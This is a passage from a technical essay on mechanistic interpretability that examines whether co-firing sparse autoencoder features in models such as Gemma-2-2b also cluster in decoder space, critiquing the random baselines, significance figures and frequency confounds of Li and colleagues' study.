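The most direct evidence comes from comparing pairs of features, without grouping them first. For each feature, Li and colleagues found the k-th nearest neighbour by cosine similarity and calculated the phi coefficient between the two. They plotted the distribution of these coefficients over all features for each value of k, along with the distribution for randomly chosen partners.

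Closer neighbours had higher phi coefficients, so features that point in similar directions tend to fire in the same blocks of text, and this tendency weakens with distance. The result does not depend on the number of groups, on how spectral clustering treats negative values or on anyone's choice of examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* relied on people to judge relatedness from the labels, whereas this test measures it by which features fire together in the text and includes every feature.

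Counting co-occurrence over blocks of 256 tokens probably strengthens the measured link between firing together and pointing in similar directions. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from firing two nearly identical features on the same token, since one is usually enough. The two features might instead fire on different tokens in the same document, and a 256-token block would count them as co-occurring. A test of single tokens could find a much weaker link, or even the opposite one, for the closest pairs.

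The effect was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. The single-word features common in the earliest layers can be similar without firing in the same text. For example, "color" and "colour" mean the same thing, but a writer normally uses only one of them. By the middle of the model, more features respond to the topic or type of text, and two features for similar topics are likely to fire in the same document. This would explain the difference, though two layers are not enough to show a trend.

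The neighbour test also can't show whether thousands of code features form one region or hundreds of separate patches, because it only describes pairs. The classifier doesn't have this limit.

### Compact, separable and neighbour-enriched groups

"Close together" can mean at least three things for a group of features. The group is compact if its members have clearly higher cosine similarity to each other than to other features. It is separable if a hyperplane can divide it from the rest. It is neighbour-enriched if its members' nearest neighbours belong to the group more often than expected by chance.

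In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a set of vectors can easily have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose 16,384 vectors are split into two equal groups. Along one chosen direction, every vector in the first group has a component of +0.1 and every vector in the second has −0.1, and the vectors are otherwise random. The average cosine between two members of the same group is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the random parts average out. Random cosines in this space have a standard deviation of 0.021, about twice that average, so a guess from one pair's cosine about whether the two vectors belong to the same group would be right only about 69% of the time.

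A linear classifier nevertheless separates the groups almost perfectly. The component along the special direction is enough to tell them apart, because it is always +0.1 in one group and −0.1 in the other. Flipping the sign of the second group's vectors and averaging all 13,100 training vectors gives this direction to within about five degrees, because the random parts largely cancel.

About 98% of the nearest neighbours in this example belong to the feature's own group, even though the average cosines differ so little. The nearest neighbour is the feature with the highest of more than 16,000 cosines, and that highest value nearly always comes from the group with the slightly higher average. But it is only about 0.09, compared with 0.08 in a random cloud, so the neighbours are hardly any nearer than chance.

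The table also gives approximate calculated values for three other arrangements of the same number of vectors. In the last arrangement, the vectors come in pairs, and each pair is placed at random and assigned to a group by a coin toss.

| Arrangement | Average cosine within a group | Nearest neighbour in the same group | Accuracy on held-out vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has a component of 0.6 along its own centre | 0.36 | 100% | 100% |
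| Components of +0.1 and −0.1 along one direction | 0.01 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Components of +0.04 and −0.04 along one direction | 0.002 | 65% | nearly 100% |
| Scattered pairs with a cosine of 0.7 | 0.0001 | 100% | under 60% |

The classifier scores nearly the same on the first three arrangements, though only the first is compact, so high accuracy does not prove that a group is a compact cluster. The scattered pairs have perfect neighbour scores but no large-scale structure. A classifier still does slightly better than 50% on them because most test vectors have their partner in the training set. These pairs are a simple version of feature families, and the effect in this simple form is much too small to explain a score of 80%.

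The results for Gemma-2-2b are good evidence that the functional groups are partly separable and that features tend to fire with their neighbours. They do not establish that the code and mathematics features are compact, which "lobe" would suggest to most people. Li and colleagues do not report the average cosine within or between groups. Anyone with the group labels and the decoder vectors could calculate the average within a large group in a few lines of code, because it is almost exactly the squared length of the group's mean vector.

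Features can also be related without pointing in similar directions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups decoder vectors that share a subspace of a few dimensions, using a version of k-means that fits a subspace to each cluster instead of a centre. Two vectors in the same cluster can be perpendicular or even opposite. Features arranged in a circle, like those for the days of the week, would belong together by this definition, but several pairs have negative cosines, so a method based on cosine similarity would tend to split them up.

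### Other autoencoders, layers and models

How close two related features lie also depends on the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares two SAEs for Gemini, Google's commercial model, using features for words that begin with "a" or with particular pairs of letters such as "ab". It selects the best feature for each of 23 beginnings, two of which share a feature, leaving 22 different features. The median cosine among them is 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008, which is nearly perpendicular, in the SAE with 131,072 features.

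These features appear to be neighbours in the first SAE but not in the second. The larger SAE also allows twice as many features to fire at once, 128 instead of 64, so size may not be the only cause of the difference. The comparison also covers only one small family of spelling features, which may behave differently from features for a subject such as programming. Still, a result from a single SAE with 16,384 features needs checking at other sizes before anyone treats it as a property of the model.

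For the functional groups, Li and colleagues report AMI and classifier scores only for that one SAE at layer 12. The neighbour test also covers layer 0. A summary from their institute lists as an open question whether the structure holds across model families and scales. It also claims that code features "form their own region", separate from mathematics. This goes further than the paper, which puts the two in the same group.

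There appears to be no published repeat of the whole test on another model, though one may well exist. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) covers part of it by grouping features by their activity in Gemma-2-2b, a larger Gemma 2 model and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. It covers every layer of Gemma-2-2b and Llama. It uses sentences instead of blocks of 256 tokens, and its groups did better on held-out datasets than a comparison based on individual neurons. This supports the idea that grouping features by activity is useful in more than one model, but it isn't evidence about whether the groups occupy regions of the space.

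*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clusters decoder vectors by position alone, in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For Mistral, it links any two vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treats each connected set as a cluster. It then counts how many dimensions are needed to capture 80% of the variation within each cluster of more than three vectors. The typical cluster has 2.18 times as many vectors as needed dimensions in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral. So tight local clusters exist in these models too, and their members overlap enough to be partly redundant. Clustering by position doesn't show whether the features in a cluster also fire in the same documents.

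The materials for a full repeat are already public. Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes. One of them, which *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses for an unrelated purpose, closely matches the SAE in the original test. It has 16,384 features at layer 12 of a model with 4 billion parameters. The residual stream there has 2,560 dimensions, so random cosines have a spread of 0.020, almost the same as in Gemma-2-2b. Unlike the original model, this one has been further trained to follow instructions, so a different result could come from that training or from the newer model family.

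## Choosing the random baseline

In Gemma-2-2b, the match between functional groups and positions has an AMI of about 0.06 and a classifier accuracy of about 80%. To judge these scores, we need to know what the same measurements would give if position and function were unrelated. Researchers usually estimate this by randomising part of the data and repeating the measurement many times. Li and colleagues did so and reported that the real AMI was 954 standard deviations above its random baseline, and the real accuracy 74 above its own. These figures rule out luck, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. They also don't rule out explanations unrelated to subject matter, because the randomisation removed much more than the subjects of the features.

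### What the shuffle and the random vectors test

For the AMI, Li and colleagues shuffled the position-based cluster labels among the features. This broke only the pairing between a feature's functional group and its spatial cluster, leaving the feature cloud, the functional groups and the sizes of all groups unchanged. The shuffle tests the hypothesis that the two are independent, which the result easily rejects.

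Keeping the group sizes fixed is good practice. The source code of spectralbrain, a Python package for brain mapping, includes a note that AMI and similar scores depend on the number and size of the groups, so users should compare equally fine groupings or use a baseline with matching group sizes.

For the classifier, Li and colleagues kept the functional groups but replaced every decoder vector with a random one, drawn from a Gaussian distribution and scaled to length one, which spreads the vectors evenly over the sphere. They then retrained the classifier on these vectors. This baseline assumes both that the directions are evenly spread and that they are unrelated to the groups, but only the second assumption affects the score. A classifier can't predict a new feature's group from a vector drawn without regard to the groups, even if the vectors are unevenly spread. So the result of 74 standard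 deviations rejects much the same hypothesis as the result of 954, that position and function are independent.

Many arrangements violate independence. Code features might fill one region of the space or a few hundred scattered patches. Rare features might gather in one part of the cloud and also be more common in one functional group. The SAE might contain many families of near-copies. Both randomisations destroy all of these arrangements, so a comparison with either one can't show which are present.

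### How many groups the figures refer to

The published caption leaves out the number of groups (in the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues describe the clustering as "with into lobes"). Two groups fit the 954, as the previous section showed, and a general formula shows that larger numbers fit worse. For N features in k equal groups, shuffling gives AMI values with a standard deviation of about

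(k − 1) / (√2 · N · ln k)

With 16,384 features, 954 of these standard deviations equal an AMI of 0.059 for two groups, 0.075 for three and 0.16 for ten. Only the two-group value matches the reported score of about 0.06.

The figure of 74 standard deviations is harder to reproduce. For a test set of about 3,277 features in two equal groups, random vectors should give accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.0087. A score of 80% would then be 34 standard deviations above chance, and a perfect score would be only 57 above. For 80% to be 74 above, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.004. Averaging over several train-test splits could produce a value that small. Groups of clearly unequal size could too, because a classifier trained on noise would then predict the larger group nearly every time, but Li and colleagues describe the two groups as roughly equal. The accuracy is far from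 chance in any case, but anyone repeating the test should work out the standard deviation from the published code.

### Significance and size

The number of standard deviations above the baseline is a poor measure of how strong a match is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 features are divided into two equal spatial clusters and, separately, into two equal functional groups. Shuffling gives AMI values with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so a real AMI of 0.10 would lie about 1,000 standard deviations above the baseline. But the two groupings would agree on only about 68% of the features, compared with 50% by chance, so a feature's spatial cluster would still be a poor guide to its functional group.

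The number of standard deviations depends heavily on the number of features. With the same 68% agreement, 1,000 features would give about 100 standard deviations and 100,000 would give about 10,000. SAEs range from hundreds of features to tens of millions, so differences in this count between SAEs mostly reflect their widths.

The number of standard deviations also depends on the choice of score. For a weak match, AMI grows roughly with the square of the agreement beyond chance, which inflates the number. If we instead score the same invented example by the share of features on which the groupings agree, shuffling gives a standard deviation of 0.005, and 68% is 37 standard deviations above 50%. The real result also falls from 954 standard deviations to 37 when scored by agreement, which is about 64%. The 954 therefore reflects a weaker relationship than the 74, for which the classifier was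 right about 80% of the time.

Neither figure converts into a meaningful probability. If someone runs 1,000 shuffles and none reaches the real score, the data support a p-value of about 0.001. Claiming a smaller p-value requires assuming the shape of the distribution's far tail, and for two groups the shuffled AMI doesn't follow a bell curve. With so many features, almost any systematic link between position and function will be statistically significant, so the effect size and the choice of baseline matter much more than the p-value.

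### The shape of the cloud

Real decoder vectors don't form a round cloud the way random unit vectors do. To measure this, Li and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the decoder vectors, which describes how much the cloud spreads in each direction. The matrix's eigenvectors are the cloud's main axes, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. In a perfectly round cloud, all the eigenvalues would be equal.

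A finite random sample never varies exactly equally in every direction. For 16,384 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between 0.39 and 1.89 times the average, with the largest only about 10% above the hundredth largest. The eigenvalues of the actual features fall much faster, roughly following a power law in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k raised to a negative exponent, called the slope. Fitting the 100 largest, Li and colleagues found slopes of −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. A slope of −0.47 makes the first eigenvalue 8.7 times the hundredth, and −0.25 makes it about three times.

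The paper suggests that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. The slope is much less steep for the model's activations than for the SAE's decoder vectors, so the decoder vectors don't simply copy the shape of the activations. The paper leaves the reason open.

This unevenness, or anisotropy, doesn't depend on which feature has which decoder vector. If we swap the vectors of a Python feature and a recipe feature, and do the same for thousands of other pairs, the set of points stays the same and so does every eigenvalue. A cloud can therefore have a slope of −0.47 even if its features are placed without regard to subject.

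Anisotropy matters most for claims about raw cosines. If the eigenvalues add up to 1 and the cloud is centred on zero, the average squared cosine between two random vectors is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The spread of the cosines is the square root of that sum. It is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, at 0.021 in Gemma-2-2b. If the −0.47 slope held across all 2,304 directions, the spread would be 0.029, and a typical nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.11 instead of 0.08.

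At this strength, anisotropy raises the chance level noticeably, but far too little to explain the neighbourhoods. In the GPT-2 example, the "make sure" feature had a cosine of 0.35 with its nearest match, compared with 0.11 for evenly spread directions. A similar slope in GPT-2 would raise the 0.11 to about 0.15. These figures are rough because the power law describes only the largest eigenvalues. A cloud whose average vector is not zero would also have higher cosines.

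### Clumping and a conflict over its sign

A cloud can be anisotropic and still smooth, like a cigar of evenly scattered points, or it can have clumps within its overall shape. To separate the two, Li and colleagues compared the entropy of the cloud with that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. Entropy here measures how widely a distribution spreads its points. Of all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the most, so clumps show up as a shortfall. They define "clustering entropy" as that shortfall,

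clustering entropy = H(Gaussian) − H(features)

which means that a larger value indicates more clumping. They estimate the entropy of the features from the distances between near neighbours, after reducing the cloud to its 100 widest directions.

They conclude that the cloud is strongly clustered "particularly in the middle layers", but they also report lower clustering entropy there, which by their own definition means weaker clustering. Perhaps the plot shows the plain entropy of the features, in which case a dip would support the conclusion, or perhaps the conclusion is backwards and clustering is weaker in those layers.

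The entropy of a Gaussian contains half the sum of the logarithms of the covariance eigenvalues, while Li and colleagues print the whole sum. Their formula would be correct if the symbol stood for standard deviations, but they define it as the eigenvalues. If the code contains the same mistake, the error would vary between layers, because the volume of the cloud does. Until someone checks the code, this measurement doesn't establish which layers are the most clustered.

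### How often a feature fires

The link between firing frequency and position is a more serious problem for the functional groups. To study it, Li and colleagues ordered the principal axes of the model's activations from most to least variance and gave each feature a score based on that order. The score is the average position of the axes, weighted by the squared component of the feature's decoder vector along each one, divided by the number of axes. A vector along the first axis scores almost 0, one along the last scores 1, and a random direction scores about 0.5.

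Rare features tend to score lower, which is how a classifier could use position to infer firing frequency.

Firing frequency can also affect the functional groups, even though phi corrects for it. If one feature fires in 1% of blocks and another in 50%, their phi is at most 0.10, even if the rare one never fires without the common one. Phi can be high only between features of similar frequency, so spectral clustering may group features partly by how often they fire.

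Li and colleagues don't report how often the features in each group fire, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that half of all features are rare, that rare features make up 70% of one functional group and 30% of the other, and that a classifier can tell rare from common by position 90% of the time. If it predicts the group from rarity alone, it will be right in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases. On 3,277 test features, that is 18 standard deviations above the random-vector baseline, even though the classifier has learned nothing about mathematics or code. Frequency could account for a good part of the gap between 50% and 80%.

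The neighbour test, which compares real neighbours with randomly chosen partners, has the same flaw. A real neighbour probably resembles the feature in frequency more than a random partner does, and similar frequencies allow a higher phi. Drawing each random partner from features of about the same frequency would fix this.

### What brain mapping learned about shuffling

Neuroscientists met a related problem when comparing maps of the cortex, such as a map of its thickness and a map of a gene's activity. Neighbouring points on the cortex tend to have similar values, so a map with 10,000 points may contain only as much independent information as 100 separate patches. The correlation between two unrelated maps of this kind would then have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Randomly shuffling the points of one map destroys its smoothness and reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. Against this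 shuffled baseline, a correlation of 0.2 would seem to be 20 standard deviations from zero when it is only two.

Researchers devised the spin test to deal with this. They inflate the cortex to a sphere, rotate one map by a random angle and compare it with the other map again. The rotation keeps neighbouring points together and breaks only the alignment of the two maps. Repeating it thousands of times gives a baseline for two unrelated smooth maps.

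Whether the objection applies to the feature cloud depends on the claim. If the claim is that functional groups are localised at all, the smoothness of the functional labels over the cloud is the finding itself, and an ordinary shuffle should destroy it. The AMI, however, compares functional groups with spatial clusters, which are two maps of the same cloud. Spatial clustering tends to split a cloud along its widest directions, and any labelling that varies smoothly along those directions will match the split to some extent. An AMI of 0.06 might therefore show only that the functional labels vary smoothly, not that they follow the cloud's main divisions.

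A literal spin test wouldn't help, because it would destroy the smoothness of the labels much as a shuffle does. On the cortex, every rotated point lands close to some original point and can take its value. But in 2,304 dimensions, a randomly rotated decoder vector would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the nearest original one, so two features that were close neighbours would usually take their labels from unrelated places.

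A workable substitute is to generate random labellings that are as smooth as the real one. For each labelling, we could draw a random direction, label each feature by the side it falls on, and flip some labels until neighbours agree as often as they do in the real groups. The baseline would be the AMI between these labellings and the spatial clusters. It would be useless for the classifier test, because the classifier can, by construction, predict any split along a direction.

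### Do nonsense concepts have the same geometry?

A dispute about another geometric claim shows how the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors that a model uses in its last step to score each possible next word. They whitened these vectors, centring and rescaling them to have the same spread in every direction, and estimated one vector for each concept from a list of its words. In Google's Gemma, they found that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". The vectors for categories below a concept, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

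*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same analysis on two other sets of words, one of emotions and one of five made-up categories with about a hundred unrelated words each. The nonsense categories gave right angles and simplices too. In a plot of the emotions, sadness was perpendicular to the step between joy and sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The post attributes this to the space having 2,048 dimensions, where random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. A commenter who drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, though smaller ones than for the animals.

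Another commenter suspected that whitening caused the geometry, since it pushes vectors towards right angles by design. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a fuller version of the criticism by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, tests this directly. Random vectors that didn't come from a trained model showed the same geometry after whitening.

One of the criticised paper's authors replied in the comments on the post. He wrote that the emotion plot hadn't used an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, so the two were far from perpendicular. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described several that his team had added.

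One of these shuffled the words among the vectors, so that a child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles survived. Simple averages show why. Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Let c be the average of the first three and p the average of all six. Then

p · c = 3 × (1/6) × (1/3) = 1/6 and p · p = 6 × (1/36) = 1/6

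so p · (c − p) is exactly zero. The right angle comes from using the same words twice, and their meaning plays no part. (The actual estimates are more complicated than averages, but the overlap has a similar effect.)

The team then estimated parent and child from separate words. In the example, p · c becomes zero, and the cosine between p and c − p becomes −0.58. In this test the shuffled categories lost their right angles while the real ones kept them, which is good evidence that meaning contributes to the perpendicularity. The simplices still aren't evidence of meaning, because random words form them too. The author replied that the paper's contribution was to define concept vectors with a length, from which the simplices follow.

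Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. High dimension alone can therefore produce right angles, but it can't produce the closeness between related features that Li and colleagues claim. The separate-words test still applies to both claims. A good baseline keeps whatever the procedure builds in and destroys only the property being tested. For the functional groups, it should keep the shape of the cloud, the frequencies and the families of similar features, but break the link with subject matter.

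### Stricter baselines

The table lists the published baselines first and then stricter ones.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | Run for the functional groups or neighbour test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cluster labels | The cloud and all group sizes | Every link between position and function | Yes, for the AMI |
| Random unit vectors | The functional groups | The whole arrangement of the cloud | Yes, for the classifier |
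| Random partners | The cloud and all firing records | The link between closeness and joint firing | Yes, for the neighbour test |
| Random vectors with matched covariance | The spread in each direction | Clumps, neighbourhoods and links with function | No, only for clustering entropy |
| Shuffle within frequency bands | The cloud and the link between frequency and position | Any other link between position and function | Apparently not |
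| Shuffle of whole families | The cloud and its families of similar features | Any arrangement larger than a family | Apparently not |
| Groups from another corpus | The model, the SAE and all positions | Anything specific to The Pile's mix of text | Apparently not |

To match the covariance, we draw Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real decoder vectors and scale them to length one. This is the right comparison for nearest-neighbour cosines or for the average cosine within a group. It would leave the classifier's baseline at 50%, because the new vectors are still unrelated to the groups. It is also slightly too strict, because a gap between code and English features would increase the variance of the real vectors in one direction, and the random vectors would be drawn with that extra variance.

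Shuffling labels within frequency bands does affect the classifier. We sort the features by how often they fire, cut the list into, say, 20 bands, and shuffle the functional labels only within each band. Each group then keeps its mix of rare and common features. In the example with rare features, the classifier would still score 66% after this shuffle, so only the accuracy above 66% would need another explanation. Wide bands leave some of the frequency effect uncontrolled, and very narrow ones contain too few features to shuffle.

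Families of similar features can raise the accuracy much more than the scattered pairs in the previous section did. Suppose the 16,384 features form 2,048 randomly placed families of eight, with a cosine of 0.5 between members, and a coin toss assigns each whole family to one of two groups. Neither group has its own region, but for any test feature, most of the other members of its family are in the training set. Even a classifier that only compares a feature with the average vector of each group would be right about 73% of the time. Real SAEs are less regular than this, but 73% is close enough to the published accuracy of 80% that the published result alone can't establish a large region for code and mathematics.

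To deal with families, we can either shuffle the labels of whole families, which gives a baseline like the 73%, or keep one feature from each family and repeat the test on those. The second method leaves fewer features to train on, which by itself lowers the accuracy, so the fair comparison is with a random subset of features of the same size. Both methods need a definition of a family. Linking features with a cosine above 0.7 would group little more than versions of the same feature, while a threshold of 0.3 could merge whole neighbourhoods and remove the structure we are testing for. Reporting the result at several thresholds would show at what scale the effect disappears.

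Families also make the 954 too large, because a shuffle treats every feature as an independent case. If features came in families of eight that always shared both labels, there would be only 2,048 independent cases, and the 954 would fall to about 120. That would still be overwhelming, but it would reflect a quite different kind of structure.

The last row concerns the text, because the functional groups depend on the corpus. Computing the groups separately on two halves of The Pile would show how stable they are. If the two versions agree on only 90% of the features, no classifier can be expected to match either version perfectly. A collection with a different mix of text would be a harder test. If position predicts the new groups as well as the old ones, the match between position and functional group doesn't depend on The Pile's mix.

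A related baseline randomises the firing records and leaves the positions unchanged. For each feature, we shuffle its record among blocks of the same document type, so that it fires in as many code blocks as before but in different ones. In the example from the section on grouping, two features that fire only in code, independently of each other, keep their phi of 0.44. If groups made from the shuffled records match the positions as well as the original groups do, document type accounts for the whole match, and which features fire together within a type adds nothing.

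Controls that use an untrained model or retrain the SAE address what causes the structure. The baselines in the table take much less computation. A shuffle within frequency bands needs only the group labels, the decoder vectors and one firing count per feature, and Li and colleagues have published their code.

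## Repeating the test on small groups of features

Li and colleagues' main result is that groups of features that fire together also cluster in space, with the condition "at coarse enough scale". Their published scores of 954 and 74 standard deviations appear to be for just two groups, and their neighbour test covers single pairs. Groups of a few to a few dozen features, the size of a familiar set such as the months of the year, fall between these two scales.

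A search for such groups can start with features that lie close together and check what they respond to, or start with features that fire together and check where they lie. The two searches can give different answers on the same data. Suppose each feature tends to fire with fifty others, including all five of its close neighbours. The first search would show a perfect match between position and firing, but the second would show that only one in ten of the features that fire with a given feature is close to it.

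### Dense patches in the feature cloud

Unlike spectral clustering, HDBSCAN can leave features out of its clusters. It first measures the distance from each point to, say, its third-nearest neighbour, which is small where points are dense. It then treats any two points as at least as far apart as the larger of their neighbour distances, which pushes isolated points away from everything else. Next it links points in order of distance, so that small clusters merge into larger ones, and keeps the clusters that last over a wide range of distances before merging. It labels the remaining points as noise.

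One team ran the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors of public SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. The algorithm labelled more than 90% of the features as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2b. In the best layer of GPT-2 small, it placed about 35% of the features in clusters.

A feature labelled as noise can still have related neighbours. HDBSCAN needs clear differences in density, which are rare in thousands of dimensions. If a feature has a cosine of 0.2 with its nearest neighbours, well above chance, their cosine distance (one minus the cosine) is 0.8, compared with 1.0 for a typical random feature. That difference may be too small to form a cluster. The share of noise also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size.

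The clusters that HDBSCAN does find are easy to interpret. One in the first layer of GPT-2 has 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another in layer 5 has eight features for days of the week and the word "yesterday".

Two other clusters fit the idea of small functional groups less well. One has five features for different uses of the word "side", and the other has features for "points" in percentages, scores and directions. The features in each cluster apparently lie close together because they respond to the same word. Interest rates and basketball scores are both described in "points" but seldom appear in the same document, so counting joint firings over blocks of text could easily miss the connection.

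### Two thousand clusters, two clear shapes

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Liao and colleagues used clusters of decoder vectors to look for concepts that need more than one direction. For each cluster, they took the tokens on which any member fired, reconstructed the activations using only that cluster's features, and plotted the result along its main axes of variation. They divided the features of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters and inspected plots of the 500 with the highest average cosine. They also inspected about 2,000 clusters from Mistral-7B, where only the days of the week and the months of the year seemed clearly interesting, and both formed circles in calendar order.

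Leaving out all other features might have produced the circle for the days. To check, Engels and colleagues ran Mistral on a separate set of weekday prompts and projected its activations onto the plane they had found by clustering. The days again formed a circle.

The inspection looked for recognisable shapes and found them in two of 2,000 clusters. Visible shapes were therefore rare in these SAEs, although flat plots can hide shapes with more dimensions. The inspection didn't measure how many of the other clusters contained related features. A cluster of 17 compass directions with no particular shape would have counted as uninteresting, even though its members are obviously related.

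The team also tried grouping features by Jaccard similarity, which measures how often they fire together. At this scale, the resulting clusters differed from those based on position, and none were as interesting.

### How many dimensions a cluster needs

Another way to assess spatial clusters is to count the dimensions they occupy. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (June 2026) reports median ratios of cluster size to dimension of 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. It gives no random baseline for these ratios, and it would be wrong to compare them with 1.

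After their average is subtracted, five perpendicular vectors of equal length vary equally along four axes. The paper's threshold is 80% of this variation, which requires all four axes because 80% of four is 3.2, rounded up. The ratio of vectors to axes is therefore 5/4 = 1.25. For perpendicular clusters of other sizes above three, the ratio is between 1.25 and 1.5. The ratio is the same if every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.5, because subtracting the average removes what the vectors have in common.

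A ratio of 1.67 could mean that five vectors need three dimensions instead of four, and a ratio of 2.18 could mean that 24 vectors need 11 instead of 19. The redundancy is therefore modest in Mistral and larger in GPT-2. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the GPT-2 clusters come from spectral clustering and the Mistral clusters come from a cosine threshold of 0.5.

For Mistral, the existence of the clusters is stronger evidence than their dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, so a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations above the average. A random cloud would contain no pairs with a cosine that high.

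A tight cluster may still hold only part of what the model represents about a subject. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* selected 77 features of the Mistral SAE because they respond to names of months. Of these, the 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the group's total activation on those names.

### Do the members of a small spatial group work together?

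*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* compares small spatial groups of features with random ones. It divides 16,384 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into 512 or 768 groups whose decoder vectors share a few dimensions, then looks for groups whose combined output fills a triangle or a tetrahedron. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 features each, passed. When the features were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes, three passed.

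Each token has a position inside the triangle, given by three weights that add up to one. A group passes the main test if these weights predict the probabilities of possible next words better than the best single feature in the group does, measured over the 50 words whose probabilities vary most. If the features are merely active in different situations, one of them may predict as well as the whole set.

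The test used two samples of tokens, one near the corners of the triangles and one from their interiors. Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one sample, and two passed on both. According to the printed values, none of the three random groups passed, though the caption above them mentions one that did.

Three random groups are too few for a firm conclusion. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. Several p-values for single groups are below 10⁻¹⁴, but calculating them this way wrongly assumes that 50 next-word probabilities from the same text are independent. The screening result, 13 real groups against three random ones, is somewhat more convincing.

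The groups also differ from a code or mathematics group because most of their labels are about grammar or style, such as first, second and third person, or function words and content words. Any ordinary document contains all of these, so they would be hard to separate by counting over long blocks.

### Features that fire on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted two features as co-occurring only if both fired on the same token. They studied GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, including Gemma's layer 12, where Li and colleagues found their functional groups. For GPT-2, they used seven SAEs of layer 8, ranging from 768 to 49,152 features.

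They compared the number of joint firings with the number expected if the features were independent. In an SAE with 24,576 features, about 30 of which fire on each token, the average feature fires on 0.12% of tokens. Two independent features that each fire at this rate would share only about three tokens in a sample of two million, so several hundred shared tokens clearly indicate a relationship, but a pair with none could easily be independent.

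Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and a smaller number fired together more often. To find groups, Clarke and colleagues scored each pair by Jaccard similarity and removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. Most features ended up with no links, and only a small fraction belonged to clusters. These proportions depend partly on the cut-off, since a lower one would have linked more features.

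The clusters became smaller and fewer as the SAEs grew. Some decline in joint firing follows from arithmetic, because if the number of features doubles and about 30 still fire on each token, the expected rate at which an average pair fires together falls to a quarter. But pairs that fired together more often than expected also became less common, perhaps because narrower features are less often needed in combination.

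One cluster in Gemma-2-2b, at layer 12, contains features for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" and "all of" features fire together on phrases with meanings in between. As the text shifts from "many of" towards "almost all of", the "some of" feature weakens and the "all of" feature strengthens. In a GPT-2 cluster, features for different meanings of "how" fire together when the meaning is unclear. These groups represent shades of meaning within a phrase, a much finer distinction than that between code and English.

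Larger units of text give different groups. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* studies SAEs trained on vectors that each represent a whole text. It finds "feature families", hierarchical clusters of related concepts. Most joint firings are between features in the same family.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) builds separate graphs for the sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a biology textbook. It counts a feature as present in a chapter if the feature fires in any sentence of that chapter. The unit of text determines what kind of relationship is measured. For example, two features that both fire in every chapter but never in the same sentence have a Jaccard score of 0 for sentences and 1 for chapters.

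Winnicki and colleagues first removed features for punctuation and general prose, partly by comparing the biology book with textbooks on history and geology. In the sentence graph built from the remaining features, those active in the same chapter lie in the same area. This is partly because the selection favoured features concentrated in particular chapters. Positions in the graph also depend on which features fire together, so they don't show where the decoder vectors lie.

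### Separating direct links from shared causes

The weakness of all these counts is that two features may fire together only because both depend on a third. For example, a feature for Python comments and one for closing brackets may have no connection except that both fire in code. A conditional dependence graph aims to leave out such indirect links by connecting two features only if one helps predict the other when the remaining features are already known.

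*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* gives the mathematical basis. If variables follow a multivariate normal distribution, a zero in the inverse of their covariance matrix means that the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. The nonzero entries therefore define a graph of which variables are directly related. This inverse is difficult to compute directly when there are many variables and few observations. The paper shows that one can instead find each variable's neighbours in the graph with a separate regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and that this recovers the right graph if it is sparse enough.

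That regression is the LASSO, and running it once for every feature makes it "nodewise". To find the neighbours of feature A, it predicts A's activation from the other features by minimising

½ × mean squared error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

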